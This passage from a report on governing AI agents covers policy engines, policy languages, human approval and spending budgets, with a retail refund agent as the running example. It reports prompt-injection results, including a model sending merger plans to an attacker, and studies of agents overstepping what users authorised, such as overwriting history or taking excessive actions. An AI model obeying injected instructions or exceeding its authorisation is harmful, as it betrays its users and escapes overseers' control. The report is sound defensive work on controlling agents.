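- P, the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed on this task with their inputs and outputs.
- s∗, the action the agent proposes to take next. The engine knows its type and input but not its result.
- Σ, the shared state, which holds facts about all the company's agents. A rule that enforces the barrier between a financial firm's advisers and traders needs this.

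The policy check outputs the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output so that an auditor can reproduce a disputed decision. A language model's assessment doesn't meet that condition. The engine may still use one, but the framework treats it as another step in the path.

An action usually falls under several policies, so the engine combines their scores:

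v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

For each policy, 1 − π is the probability that the action does not violate it. The engine multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the action violates no policy, then subtracts the result from 1 to get the probability that it violates at least one.

Suppose the refund agent wants to send an email outside the company. One policy scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the agent has read. This agent has read data at level 3 of 5, which gives 0.6. Another policy raises the score as a task gets longer. The agent is at step 20 of a permitted 50, which gives 0.4. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. If the retailer has chosen to allow anything below 0.5, block anything above 0.9 and send the rest to a manager, this email goes to a manager.

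Written as a formula, the trade-off in their definition of governance is:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ vT] ≤ B

In this formula, Σ means the sum over all tasks, u is a task's value, vT is its score at the last step, and B is the risk budget. If B is 0.1, the company tolerates an average of 0.1 violating tasks finishing at any moment. The risk budget is unrelated to spending limits.

The multiplication is correct only if the policies are independent. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the true chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.6, if the less likely violation happens only alongside the other, to 1, if the two never coincide. If the retailer accidentally writes the data policy twice, the score rises from 0.76 to 0.90 although the email is no more dangerous. Twenty unrelated policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.64. The paper says the score doesn't grow artificially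 with the number of policies, but also lists this growth as an open problem.

The inputs aren't really probabilities either. An agent at step 20 has not broken a 50-step limit, so it would be wrong to say there is a 40% chance that it has. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's product, their example of the framework, treats its scores as indicators of severity. Turning the scores into probabilities would require a large collection of past tasks with the real violations labeled by hand, which they say does not yet exist at the necessary scale.

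This becomes a problem when the retailer uses the risk budget. An ordinary refund takes four steps and ends with an email to the customer. If the account data is at level 3, the last step scores 1 − (0.4 × 0.92) = 0.63. Every successful refund would count as about two thirds of a violation, so a retailer with a risk budget of 0.1 could never complete one. A better policy would check the recipient and return 0 for the customer on the order and 1 for anyone else.

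Counting only the last step can also make a task's score too low or too high. Suppose the manager approves the email that scored 0.76 and the agent then closes the case. Closing a case sends nothing outside, so the data policy returns 0, the step count gives 0.42, and the task counts as 0.42. If the engine blocks the email instead, the task ends there and counts as 0.76, even though nobody received the email. Counting the highest score among the actions that ran would fix both cases.

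The paper reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that a company using these scores would have fewer violations. However, much of the framework can be used without the scores. The paper predicts that most policies will be simple yes-or-no rules that return 0 or 1. With such rules, v is 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise, and the engine needs no probabilities. The useful part is then the list of inputs, which shows what information a given rule requires.

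### What different controls can enforce

The table compares policies that take the path into account with four more common controls.

| Control | What it can do for the retailer | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Make a forbidden email less likely | Stop the email once the model requests it |
| Access control | Keep the agent away from a tool altogether, such as the one that changes prices | Tell a proper email from a leak when the agent needs both the accounts and the email tool |
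| Content filter | Block an email that contains a card number | Recognise that an ordinary-looking address came from the wrong customer's account |
| Checks in the agent's own code | Block whatever its developers anticipated | Hold against an agent that can rewrite the code, or give outsiders independent evidence |
| Path-aware policies outside the agent | Block an email because of what the agent read earlier | Judge whether a permitted refund is wise, or see actions that avoid the enforcement point |

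How well prompts enforce a policy depends heavily on the model. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a small open model an airline's customer-service policy, and 66.3% of its tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, violated the policy. The figure was 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1-mini not to leak confidential files, but it sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials.

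Newer models can do much better, at least against attackers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Hidden instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, even with permission checks switched off, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access 19% of the time. A retailer with a very reliable model might reasonably rely on its prompt for small matters, such as the tone of an email. Relying on the prompt for payments would still be unwise, because a rare failure can be expensive and an attacker can try many times.

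Some checks don't fit neatly into the table's division between inside and outside the agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule system that hooks into LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and runs as part of the agent's loop. People can write and edit the rules separately from the agent, but an agent that can run any code might get around them. Kyvvu's engine also works with LangChain and relies on agents to call it before each step.

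### Policy languages

Companies could write policies in any programming language, but specialised languages make them easier to read and to analyse. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one of the better known. This rule, adapted from AWS's examples, lets the refund agent pay up to $200:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
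  resource == Gateway::"payments"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The lines in brackets identify the agent, the tool and the gateway, and the last line sets the limit. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits. In March 2026, AWS made a service generally available that checks calls against such rules at a gateway, outside the agent's code (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)).

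Even short rules can be wrong. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below $500. The engine would deny a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar also evaluates each request separately, as InfoQ (2026) explains, so the same request gets the same result whatever happened before. This makes Cedar policies easier to audit, but they can't describe a sequence of requests. According to AWS, the only context available to a Cedar rule in its service is the tool's inputs. The rule above would therefore permit ten refunds of $200 on the same order.

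AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions about earlier events. In one example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the past hour. The retailer could require the agent to look up an order before refunding it, or forbid outside emails after it has opened a second customer's account. But Dogwood's history covers only a single session. If a customer writes again the next day and the retailer starts a new session, Dogwood has no record of the earlier refund, so the payment system still needs to keep one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* also describes the interpreter in Dogwood's public repository as a non-production reference version.

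How much a rule can express also depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) compares versions of one policy about uploading files. The Cedar version lists the file that the agent may upload. A more flexible Dogwood version forbids uploading any copy of a confidential file unless the agent has since rewritten it. The Dogwood rule works when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent has a single tool that runs any command, the engine receives only strings of text and the rule can only be approximate. The retailer should therefore give its agent a refund tool with a field for the amount, instead of general access to the payment system.

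Palumbo and colleagues track which events may have influenced others, as well as their order. Their system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. One FORGE rule blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection in many settings, but it would block every confirmation from the refund agent, because every refund begins with an email from a stranger, requires the customer's account and ends with an email to an outsider. The retailer would again need a rule that depends on who the recipient is.

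### Turning written rules into code

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary prose, and a language model can translate them into a policy language, as AWS's service does for Cedar. But Yu and colleagues at the company Corners found that many of the rules their model extracted could not work. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have started. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

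Such checks catch rules that can't work but can miss rules that mean the wrong thing. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that tests the code for errors and contradictions, then has a language model judge whether the code matches the original text. The $500 example would pass the tests, so only the language model could catch it.

Policies can also be tested on past tasks. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over old conversations and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly. Kaptein and colleagues advise companies to run a new policy without enforcing it at first, to see what it would block.

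### Measured results

AgentSpec provides some of the earliest measurements of enforcement. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a bank transfer checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. Wang and colleagues tested the system on a household robot agent, using ten categories of dangerous instruction, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without the rules, the agent carried out between 15% and 79% of the instructions in each of nine categories and none in the tenth, while with them it carried out none. The rules reduced the agent's success on safe tasks only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

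But the researchers wrote those rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the perfect score shows that the language can express the necessary rules, but not that a company would think of them beforehand. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a sample of cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases for a programming agent and 71% of the hazards for the household robot.

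Yu and colleagues ran tests closer to the refund agent. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. They compared the agent with and without their rules at an enforcement point, keeping the policy in the prompt in both cases.

| Domain | Violating calls without enforcement | Violating calls with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
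| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The retail result is more convincing than the airline one, despite the smaller improvement. The airline agent made only a third as many changes once the rules were in force, so it had far fewer chances to break a rule, although it completed tasks more consistently. The retail agent made nearly as many changes as before and still broke the rules far less often. Both counts cover only the parts of the policy that the researchers turned into code.

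Enforcement helps stronger models less. When Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Gemini did slightly worse with enforcement on both.

Defending against attackers makes an agent fail more ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which forbade consequential actions whenever the agent had read anything untrusted, success on ordinary tasks was 33.2%. A retailer would have to decide, based on how often it is attacked, whether preventing about 13 more attacks per hundred attempts is worth failing about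 21 more ordinary tasks per hundred.

### Asking a person

An engine can avoid some of this loss by referring doubtful cases to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the engine first applies rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and leaves the rest to a person. The designers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone.

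The right amount of freedom also depends on where the agent is working. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes these autonomy tiers for agents that manage a company's servers:

| Action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production (live systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
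| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The retailer could similarly let its agent issue refunds freely in a test system with imaginary money and require approval for large refunds in the real one. Narasimha reports no measurements. His sample policy, written in another policy language called Rego, doesn't quite match the table. It covers disruptive changes only in production, so the engine would refuse them by default in development, where the table allows them automatically.

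An approval should apply to one exact action. In Narasimha's design, the system computes a digital fingerprint of the tool and its inputs when a person approves a call. If a manager approves $80 on order 5512 and the agent then requests $800, the fingerprint no longer matches and the agent needs a new approval. The approval also expires. Similarly, an example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour.

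Neither safeguard prevents an exact repeat. If the agent retries a slow payment, the second request for $80 is identical to the first, and the approval hasn't expired. AWS's example rule doesn't cancel the approval after one sale, so the retailer should make each approval usable only once.

The greater difficulty is that people approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research firm to do programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a language model,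 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own systems would presumably be more careful. But other research also suggests that human review has weaknesses. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for code by GitHub's Copilot agent rose by about 9 percentage points over time, though this could partly reflect better code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to stop asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

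Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time. A policy engine that learned from these approvals would allow actions that people had approved without review.

Letting people set their own rules doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved every action individually, some relied on a model to review the actions, and others set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could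 be "allow", "ask" or "never".

The participants who set rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those who reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. If the retailer already knows that its agent should never refund gift cards, it should forbid these refunds instead of asking a manager each time.

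When a person has to decide whether an agent may act, a more informative request helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests from an agent. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains invoice data that the user has said must not leave the company. If the request shows only the file and the recipient, the reviewer can't tell that sending it would break the user's rule.

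| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

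Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence helped only slightly more than showing the same facts in a log, and the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. At that speed, a manager would need more than four and a half hours to review 500 refunds.

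A language model can do some of this reviewing, as in Claude Code, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

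## Budgets: limiting what an agent can spend and do

An agent stuck in a loop may never request anything that a policy forbids or a manager would refuse. A budget stops the agent by limiting how much it can consume in total. The software that enforces the budget keeps a running count and refuses any action that would take the count past the limit.

### What to limit, and at which level

A company can limit how much money an agent spends, and it can also count and limit almost anything else the agent uses or does. The table gives some possible limits for the refund agent, with invented numbers.

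| What the retailer limits | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the model | 50 cents per task | A task that costs 4 cents pays out a large refund |
| Tokens | 250,000 per task | The same tokens cost four times as much on a more capable model |
| Steps | 30 requests to the model per task | A single request is enormous |
| Time | 5 minutes per task | A fast loop makes a thousand calls in that time |
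| Tool calls | 5 account lookups per task | The agent looks up the wrong person once |
| Changes per hour | 60 refunds | All 60 are mistakes |
| Value of transactions | $200 per refund and $3,000 per day | The agent leaks data, which has no price |

With the token counts used earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, an ordinary refund takes five requests and costs about 4 cents. If the agent gets stuck, the 50-cent limit would stop it at the 27th request.

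One kind of limit is often a poor substitute for another. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran an agent stuck in a retry loop under the step limits of three popular toolkits and compared its spending with a target of about half a cent. On one of Anthropic's models, spending reached 14 times the target. This is unsurprising, since step limits don't count money, but Khan included them because developers often use them to control spending.

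The retailer can set limits for a single call, a task, an agent, a team or the whole account. The usual limit on a call is a maximum length for the model's reply. Redpanda sells these controls, and its documentation, *Control & Govern*, describes caps on model spending by provider, by agent, by person or service account, and by tag, so that one cap can cover all the agents in a department. In Anthropic's example for its own gateway, every developer may spend $500 a month, and contractors also have a limit of $100 a day. The daily limit is useful because a runaway agent could otherwise use up a monthly allowance in an afternoon.

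The retailer also needs a spending cap that the model provider enforces, because requests made with stolen credentials never pass through the retailer's own software and so escape its limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who use stolen access to AI models and leave the victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Alerts and hard limits

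An alert notifies someone when spending reaches a certain amount, while a hard limit stops further spending. Providers offer both, and the two are easy to confuse.

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a company can set a monthly spending limit for its whole organisation or for one project. Requests fail at that limit only if the company has also turned on "Enforce a hard limit". Alerts don't stop requests. Recorded spending can still go slightly over a hard limit because OpenAI takes a little time to apply it.

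OpenAI has changed its approach to spending limits at least twice. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap on projects, with OpenAI rejecting requests beyond the limit. Later, a user on OpenAI's forum quoted wording that said requests would continue after a project exceeded its "monthly budget" (*How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*). A company with an older cap should therefore test it, for example by giving a spare project a one-dollar limit and trying to exceed it.

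Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the company's monthly caps on customer spending, which are $500 for new accounts, $1,000 for the next tier and $200,000 for the one above. The largest customers negotiate their own terms. A customer can also set a lower limit for itself. Once spending reaches either limit, requests fail until the next month unless somebody raises the limit. The default $200,000 cap offers little protection against an agent that overspends for a few hours.

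Both providers also limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. These rate limits slow a runaway agent but don't end its task.

Requests that exceed OpenAI's hard limits or the cap Anthropic sets fail with error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". Programs commonly respond to a 429 by waiting and trying again, which makes sense for a rate limit that clears in a minute. But an agent that reaches a monthly cap could keep retrying for weeks without anyone noticing that it has stopped working. Both companies include a more specific code in the error, which the retailer's software should check. When a customer reaches a limit it set itself, Anthropic normally returns error 400 instead, which programs are less likely to retry.

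### The ledger agent and the refilling wallet

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes one of the more expensive known failures, which involved no attacker. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

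The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, and the agent made more than four per second. If the costs were spread evenly, a hard limit of $100 would have stopped it after about 30 calls, or seven seconds. An alert at $100 would have been much less useful, because each minute someone took to respond would have cost more than $800. A five-minute limit on the task would still have allowed a bill of over $4,000.

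Churchill, whose small firm runs its own agents, also recommends checking the budget before each call, and argues that an agent should stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. Stopping for help and having narrower access to the databases would probably have done more than a spending limit to prevent the disruption to transactions. A limit would have reduced the number of bad calls, but the first 30 might have been enough to cause trouble.

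The other incident, described in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), was much smaller. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had been using an agent to write code over a weekend. He paid from a prepaid token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. When he checked his usage, he found that the weekend had cost him $1,000.

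A prepaid balance normally works as a hard limit, because the agent stops when the money runs out. Automatic refilling removes that limit. Many of Jenkins's employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself. He told Fortune that much of the waste came from the agent's mistakes and from conversations that drifted away from what he wanted. A cap wouldn't have prevented these problems, but it would have made him decide whether to keep paying for them.

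### Circuit breakers

A cap has to be high enough for the most expensive legitimate task, so a stuck agent can waste a lot before reaching it. A circuit breaker stops the agent when its behaviour looks wrong, even if it has plenty of budget left. The retailer could set one to trip when processing a refund has cost ten times the usual 4 cents, or when the agent has called the same tool with the same inputs five times.

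Narasimha, whose design is for agents that manage servers, suggests tripping the breaker if the agent has repeatedly failed to fix the same thing, if the policy engine keeps rejecting its requests, or if a change hasn't improved the problem that prompted it. The breaker then passes the case to a person. In one of Narasimha's examples, an agent keeps restarting a service when the real problem is a database elsewhere, and the restarts make matters worse. Each restart is permitted and costs little, so a spending cap would be slow to stop the agent.

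Breakers need tuning because some legitimate tasks look odd. For example, an agent might need to make six similar lookups for a customer with six damaged items. A false alarm that sends the case to a clerk takes a few minutes of the clerk's time, which is usually acceptable if it happens rarely.

Companies also need a way to stop an agent by hand. Redpanda offers a separate "kill switch" that cuts an agent off from its models, its tools and other agents. A person or a policy can trigger it.

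### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan, an independent researcher, has assembled the most systematic catalogue of budget failures so far from GitHub, where developers publish open-source software and users report bugs. The June 2026 catalogue contains 63 confirmed overruns in 21 frameworks for building or running agents, each with a quotation from the original report. Another 47 entries are weaker evidence. In 28, a framework's maintainers acknowledged a gap in its controls, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline.

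The reported losses are smaller than the ledger agent's. The largest, about $2,150 for one user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while summarising a long conversation.

Khan sorts all 110 entries, and not only the 63 overruns, by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent retries in a loop | 27 |
| The software hides or misreports costs | 22 |
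| The conversation or prompt grows out of control | 13 |
| Stored data grows out of control | 13 |
| The framework has no adequate budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to subagents multiplies the spending | 11 |
| The framework silently ignores a setting meant for the model provider | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the token count | 6 |

Some token use is hard to anticipate. In one framework, a component that observed the agent made its own model calls, and a single call could reach 2 million tokens. In another case, the text representing one image was 31 times the length the model could accept.

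To find the entries, Khan started with GitHub projects that had tags such as "ai-agent" and at least 1,000 stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks. Khan kept projects that offered a cost or token limit, or that had a bug report with runaway spending in the title. Khan then searched those projects' bug reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" and found 167 candidates, 110 of which met the criteria for inclusion.

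Two people then classified the entries independently. Khan measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. It was 0.837 for the type of case, which is high, but only 0.44 for the cause. The raters often disagreed because an incident had several causes. For example, if a framework ignores a limit on retries and the agent then retries forever, the case fits two rows of the table. The counts are therefore a rough guide to what goes wrong, and the difference between 13 and 11 means little.

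The high agreement on case type (0.837) also isn't direct evidence that 63 is the right number of confirmed overruns, because Khan separated those out in a different classification. The raters labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request, and by those labels 82 of the 110 entries are bugs.

The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, as Khan says repeatedly. Khan chose the projects partly because they had budget problems and then searched them for more. Nobody knows how many tasks the same frameworks completed without trouble, so the 63 entries can't be converted into a rate. The catalogue also leaves out closed products. In a second search, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found relevant reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the problem is confined to a few badly written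 frameworks, but one user's report was enough for a project to count, and a popular project can have thousands of users.

Khan also observes that none of the overruns in the catalogue was caught before it cost somebody money. I would expect this however good the controls were, because people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were prevented.

### Reserving money before a call

Even software that counts money correctly can let an agent exceed its cap, because nobody knows exactly what a model call will cost until the model has finished writing. If the software adds up only finished calls, it will let through the call that breaks the budget and count the overspend afterwards. Khan found that two tools that track spending, an AgentGuard-style add-on and the LiteLLM gateway, each allowed one call too many before refusing more.

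The remedy is to set aside the money first, as a hotel does when it places a hold on a guest's card. A reservation has five steps:

1. **Estimate.** The software works out the most that the next call is likely to cost, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the reply.
2. **Reserve.** It subtracts that amount from the available budget. If too little is left, it refuses the call before sending anything.
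3. **Call.** It sends the request to the model.
4. **Settle.** It reads the provider's report of the tokens used and records the actual cost.
5. **Refund.** It returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget.

Suppose the refund agent is about to send 20,000 tokens to Sonnet 5.5 and has limited the reply to 1,000. The input should cost 4 cents and the reply at most 1 cent. The provider may count the input tokens differently, so the software doubles the input estimate and reserves 9 cents. The reply is 200 tokens long, so the call costs 4.2 cents and the other 4.8 cents go back into the budget.

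If the software follows these steps, the following is always true:

money spent + money reserved ≤ cap

A new reservation can't break this rule, because the software rejects any that doesn't fit. Settling can't break it either, provided that no call costs more than its reservation, so spending stays within the cap.

That proviso depends on the estimate and also on the provider, which has to respect the limit on the reply, keep its prices the same and report usage accurately. Khan's catalogue includes cases where usage reports were missing or wrong. In a simulation where the provider reported only half of the real cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, typically by a modest amount. When the provider reported only a fifth of the cost, every session went over budget, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the provider's bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%.

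### When subagents share a budget

Reservations matter more when several subagents spend from the same budget. Suppose the retailer has capped a complicated case at $10 and the agent has already spent $8.50. It starts three subagents at once, and each is about to make a $1.20 call.

| Event | Counting finished calls only | Reserving first |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent A checks the budget | $1.50 left, so the call goes ahead | $1.50 left, so the software reserves $1.20 |
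| Subagent B checks the budget | $1.50 left, so the call goes ahead | $0.30 left, so the software refuses |
| Subagent C checks the budget | $1.50 left, so the call goes ahead | $0.30 left, so the software refuses |
| Total after the calls finish | $8.50 + 3 × $1.20 = $12.10 | $8.50 + $1.20 = $9.70 |

Without budget reservations, every check is correct and the case still goes $2.10 over its cap. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which subagent acts first. The overspending grows with the number of subagents, and a hundred would bring the total to $128.50.

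To make a reservation, the software must read the balance and subtract from it in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise it could read the balance for subagent B after reading it for A but before subtracting A's $1.20, and both calls would go ahead. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes B wait until the software has finished A's reservation.

Another solution is to divide the budget among the subagents in advance, so that none can spend another's share. But in this example each of the three would get 50 cents, which is not enough for its call, even though the whole budget would cover one call.

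Khan tested both solutions with real calls to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, running each version 30 times with three subagents per run. The sums in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

| Version | Cap | Subagents allowed to call | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, lock and reservation (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
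| Shared budget, lock and reservation (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unguarded version overspent in every run, and the others never did, though the divided budget with the smaller cap stayed within it only by doing no work. Khan wrote the unguarded code to reproduce the race, and it overspends whenever three calls cost more than the cap. Khan also turned off most of the randomness in the model's replies, which made the 30 runs nearly identical. They therefore amount to repeats of one clear demonstration and don't measure how often real agents overspend.

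Khan's software is written in the programming language Rust, which can block a program from being built if two parts of it try to use the same budget, so a developer can't forget the lock. Khan finds that an ordinary counter in Python, the language used by most of the frameworks in the catalogue, enforces the cap just as well when the developer remembers the lock.

Khan's software also works only within a single running program. If the retailer starts a new copy of the refund agent for each email, on several machines, it needs a shared service that holds the budget and makes reservations for every copy. Khan sketches such a service but hasn't evaluated one.

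### The price of caution

A reservation keeps spending within the cap only if it is at least as large as the real cost, so the estimate has to be generous. Khan's default method reserves 4 to 6 times what the calls cost. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to set aside about $3,000 a day to spend $500. This is only an entry in the company's own records if it pays the provider afterwards, but it has to keep real money idle if it pays in advance.

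Overestimating costs also stops work early. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 small tasks and a spending cap of 5 cents. It completed 22, spending 4.04 cents, and the software refused the other 18. The tasks cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more. But the software reserved more than five times the real cost of each task, so the remaining money didn't cover another reservation.

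More accurate estimates are possible. An estimator that learns from earlier calls typically reserved about twice the real cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand brought the estimate close to the real cost, but added one to two seconds to each call in most of Khan's measurements. That delay might be acceptable for a refund that takes five calls, but it would noticeably slow an agent that makes hundreds.

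Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they write out a line of thought before they answer, and providers charge for it even when they don't show it to the customer. Khan puts the hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer, and reports that the usual limit on the reply doesn't always cover it. A reservation based on the visible reply can therefore be far too small, in which case the guarantee fails. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls to cap how much a model thinks, and reserving enough for that maximum. But most calls won't use the maximum, so reservations for this kind of work came to 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

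### What a hard stop can break

The refund agent could reach its limit just after paying a customer but before sending the confirmation. If the customer hears nothing and writes again, a new copy of the agent will take the case and may pay a second $80 refund. Stopping the first copy before it sent the email would have saved only a cent or two.

The retailer can reduce this danger by deciding where the agent is allowed to stop. It could reserve enough budget for an ordinary refund before the agent begins, and not start the case if the remaining budget is too small. It could also hold back a small amount that the agent may use only for finishing, such as sending the confirmation or writing a note for a clerk. Neither measure helps if the agent gets stuck in a loop partway through a case. The software then has to stop it, and someone has to find out which steps it completed.

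When a limit covers a whole account, one agent's spending can stop all the others. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic, meaning the systems that customers are using. If an experimental marketing agent uses up the retailer's monthly allowance on the 3rd, the refund agent also stops until the 1st of the next month, unless somebody raises the limit, which lets the marketing agent spend more too. The retailer should set the limits on tasks and agents low enough that a runaway agent reaches those first, and keep the account limit as a last resort.

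A hard limit also gives attackers a way to shut a service down. Khan mentions attacks that inflate an agent's token use to run up the victim's bill. A cap reduces the financial damage, but someone who sends the refund agent hundreds of very long emails may use up the day's budget and leave everyone else without refunds. A separate limit for each customer would help, although an attacker could pose as many customers.

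### Cheap actions that do expensive harm

The cost of running an agent is a poor measure of the harm it can cause. Refunding $10,000 takes about as many tokens as refunding $10. If the refund agent approved 15 false claims of $200 each, the retailer would lose $3,000 but spend only about 60 cents on the model, too little to trigger a cap on model spending.

Limits on the value of transactions deal with this more directly. The retailer needs a limit on the total as well as on each refund. The same race can occur if several copies of the agent each find $200 left in the day's allowance and each refund a customer $200, which puts the retailer over its limit. But reserving the right amount is easier than it is for model calls because a refund request includes the amount, so the software can reserve exactly $80 for an $80 refund. The payment system is a good place to make the reservation because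 every refund passes through it, whichever copy of the agent requested it.

The retailer can also limit how many times the agent takes actions that have no price. A cap of 60 outgoing emails an hour would keep a malfunctioning agent from writing to every customer overnight. Both kinds of limit reduce the scale of a failure, but they can't prevent a single bad action that falls within them. For example, both would allow the agent to email one customer's address to another, because that uses only a fraction of a cent and one of the 60 emails.

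## Execution records: what is logged and how it can be trusted

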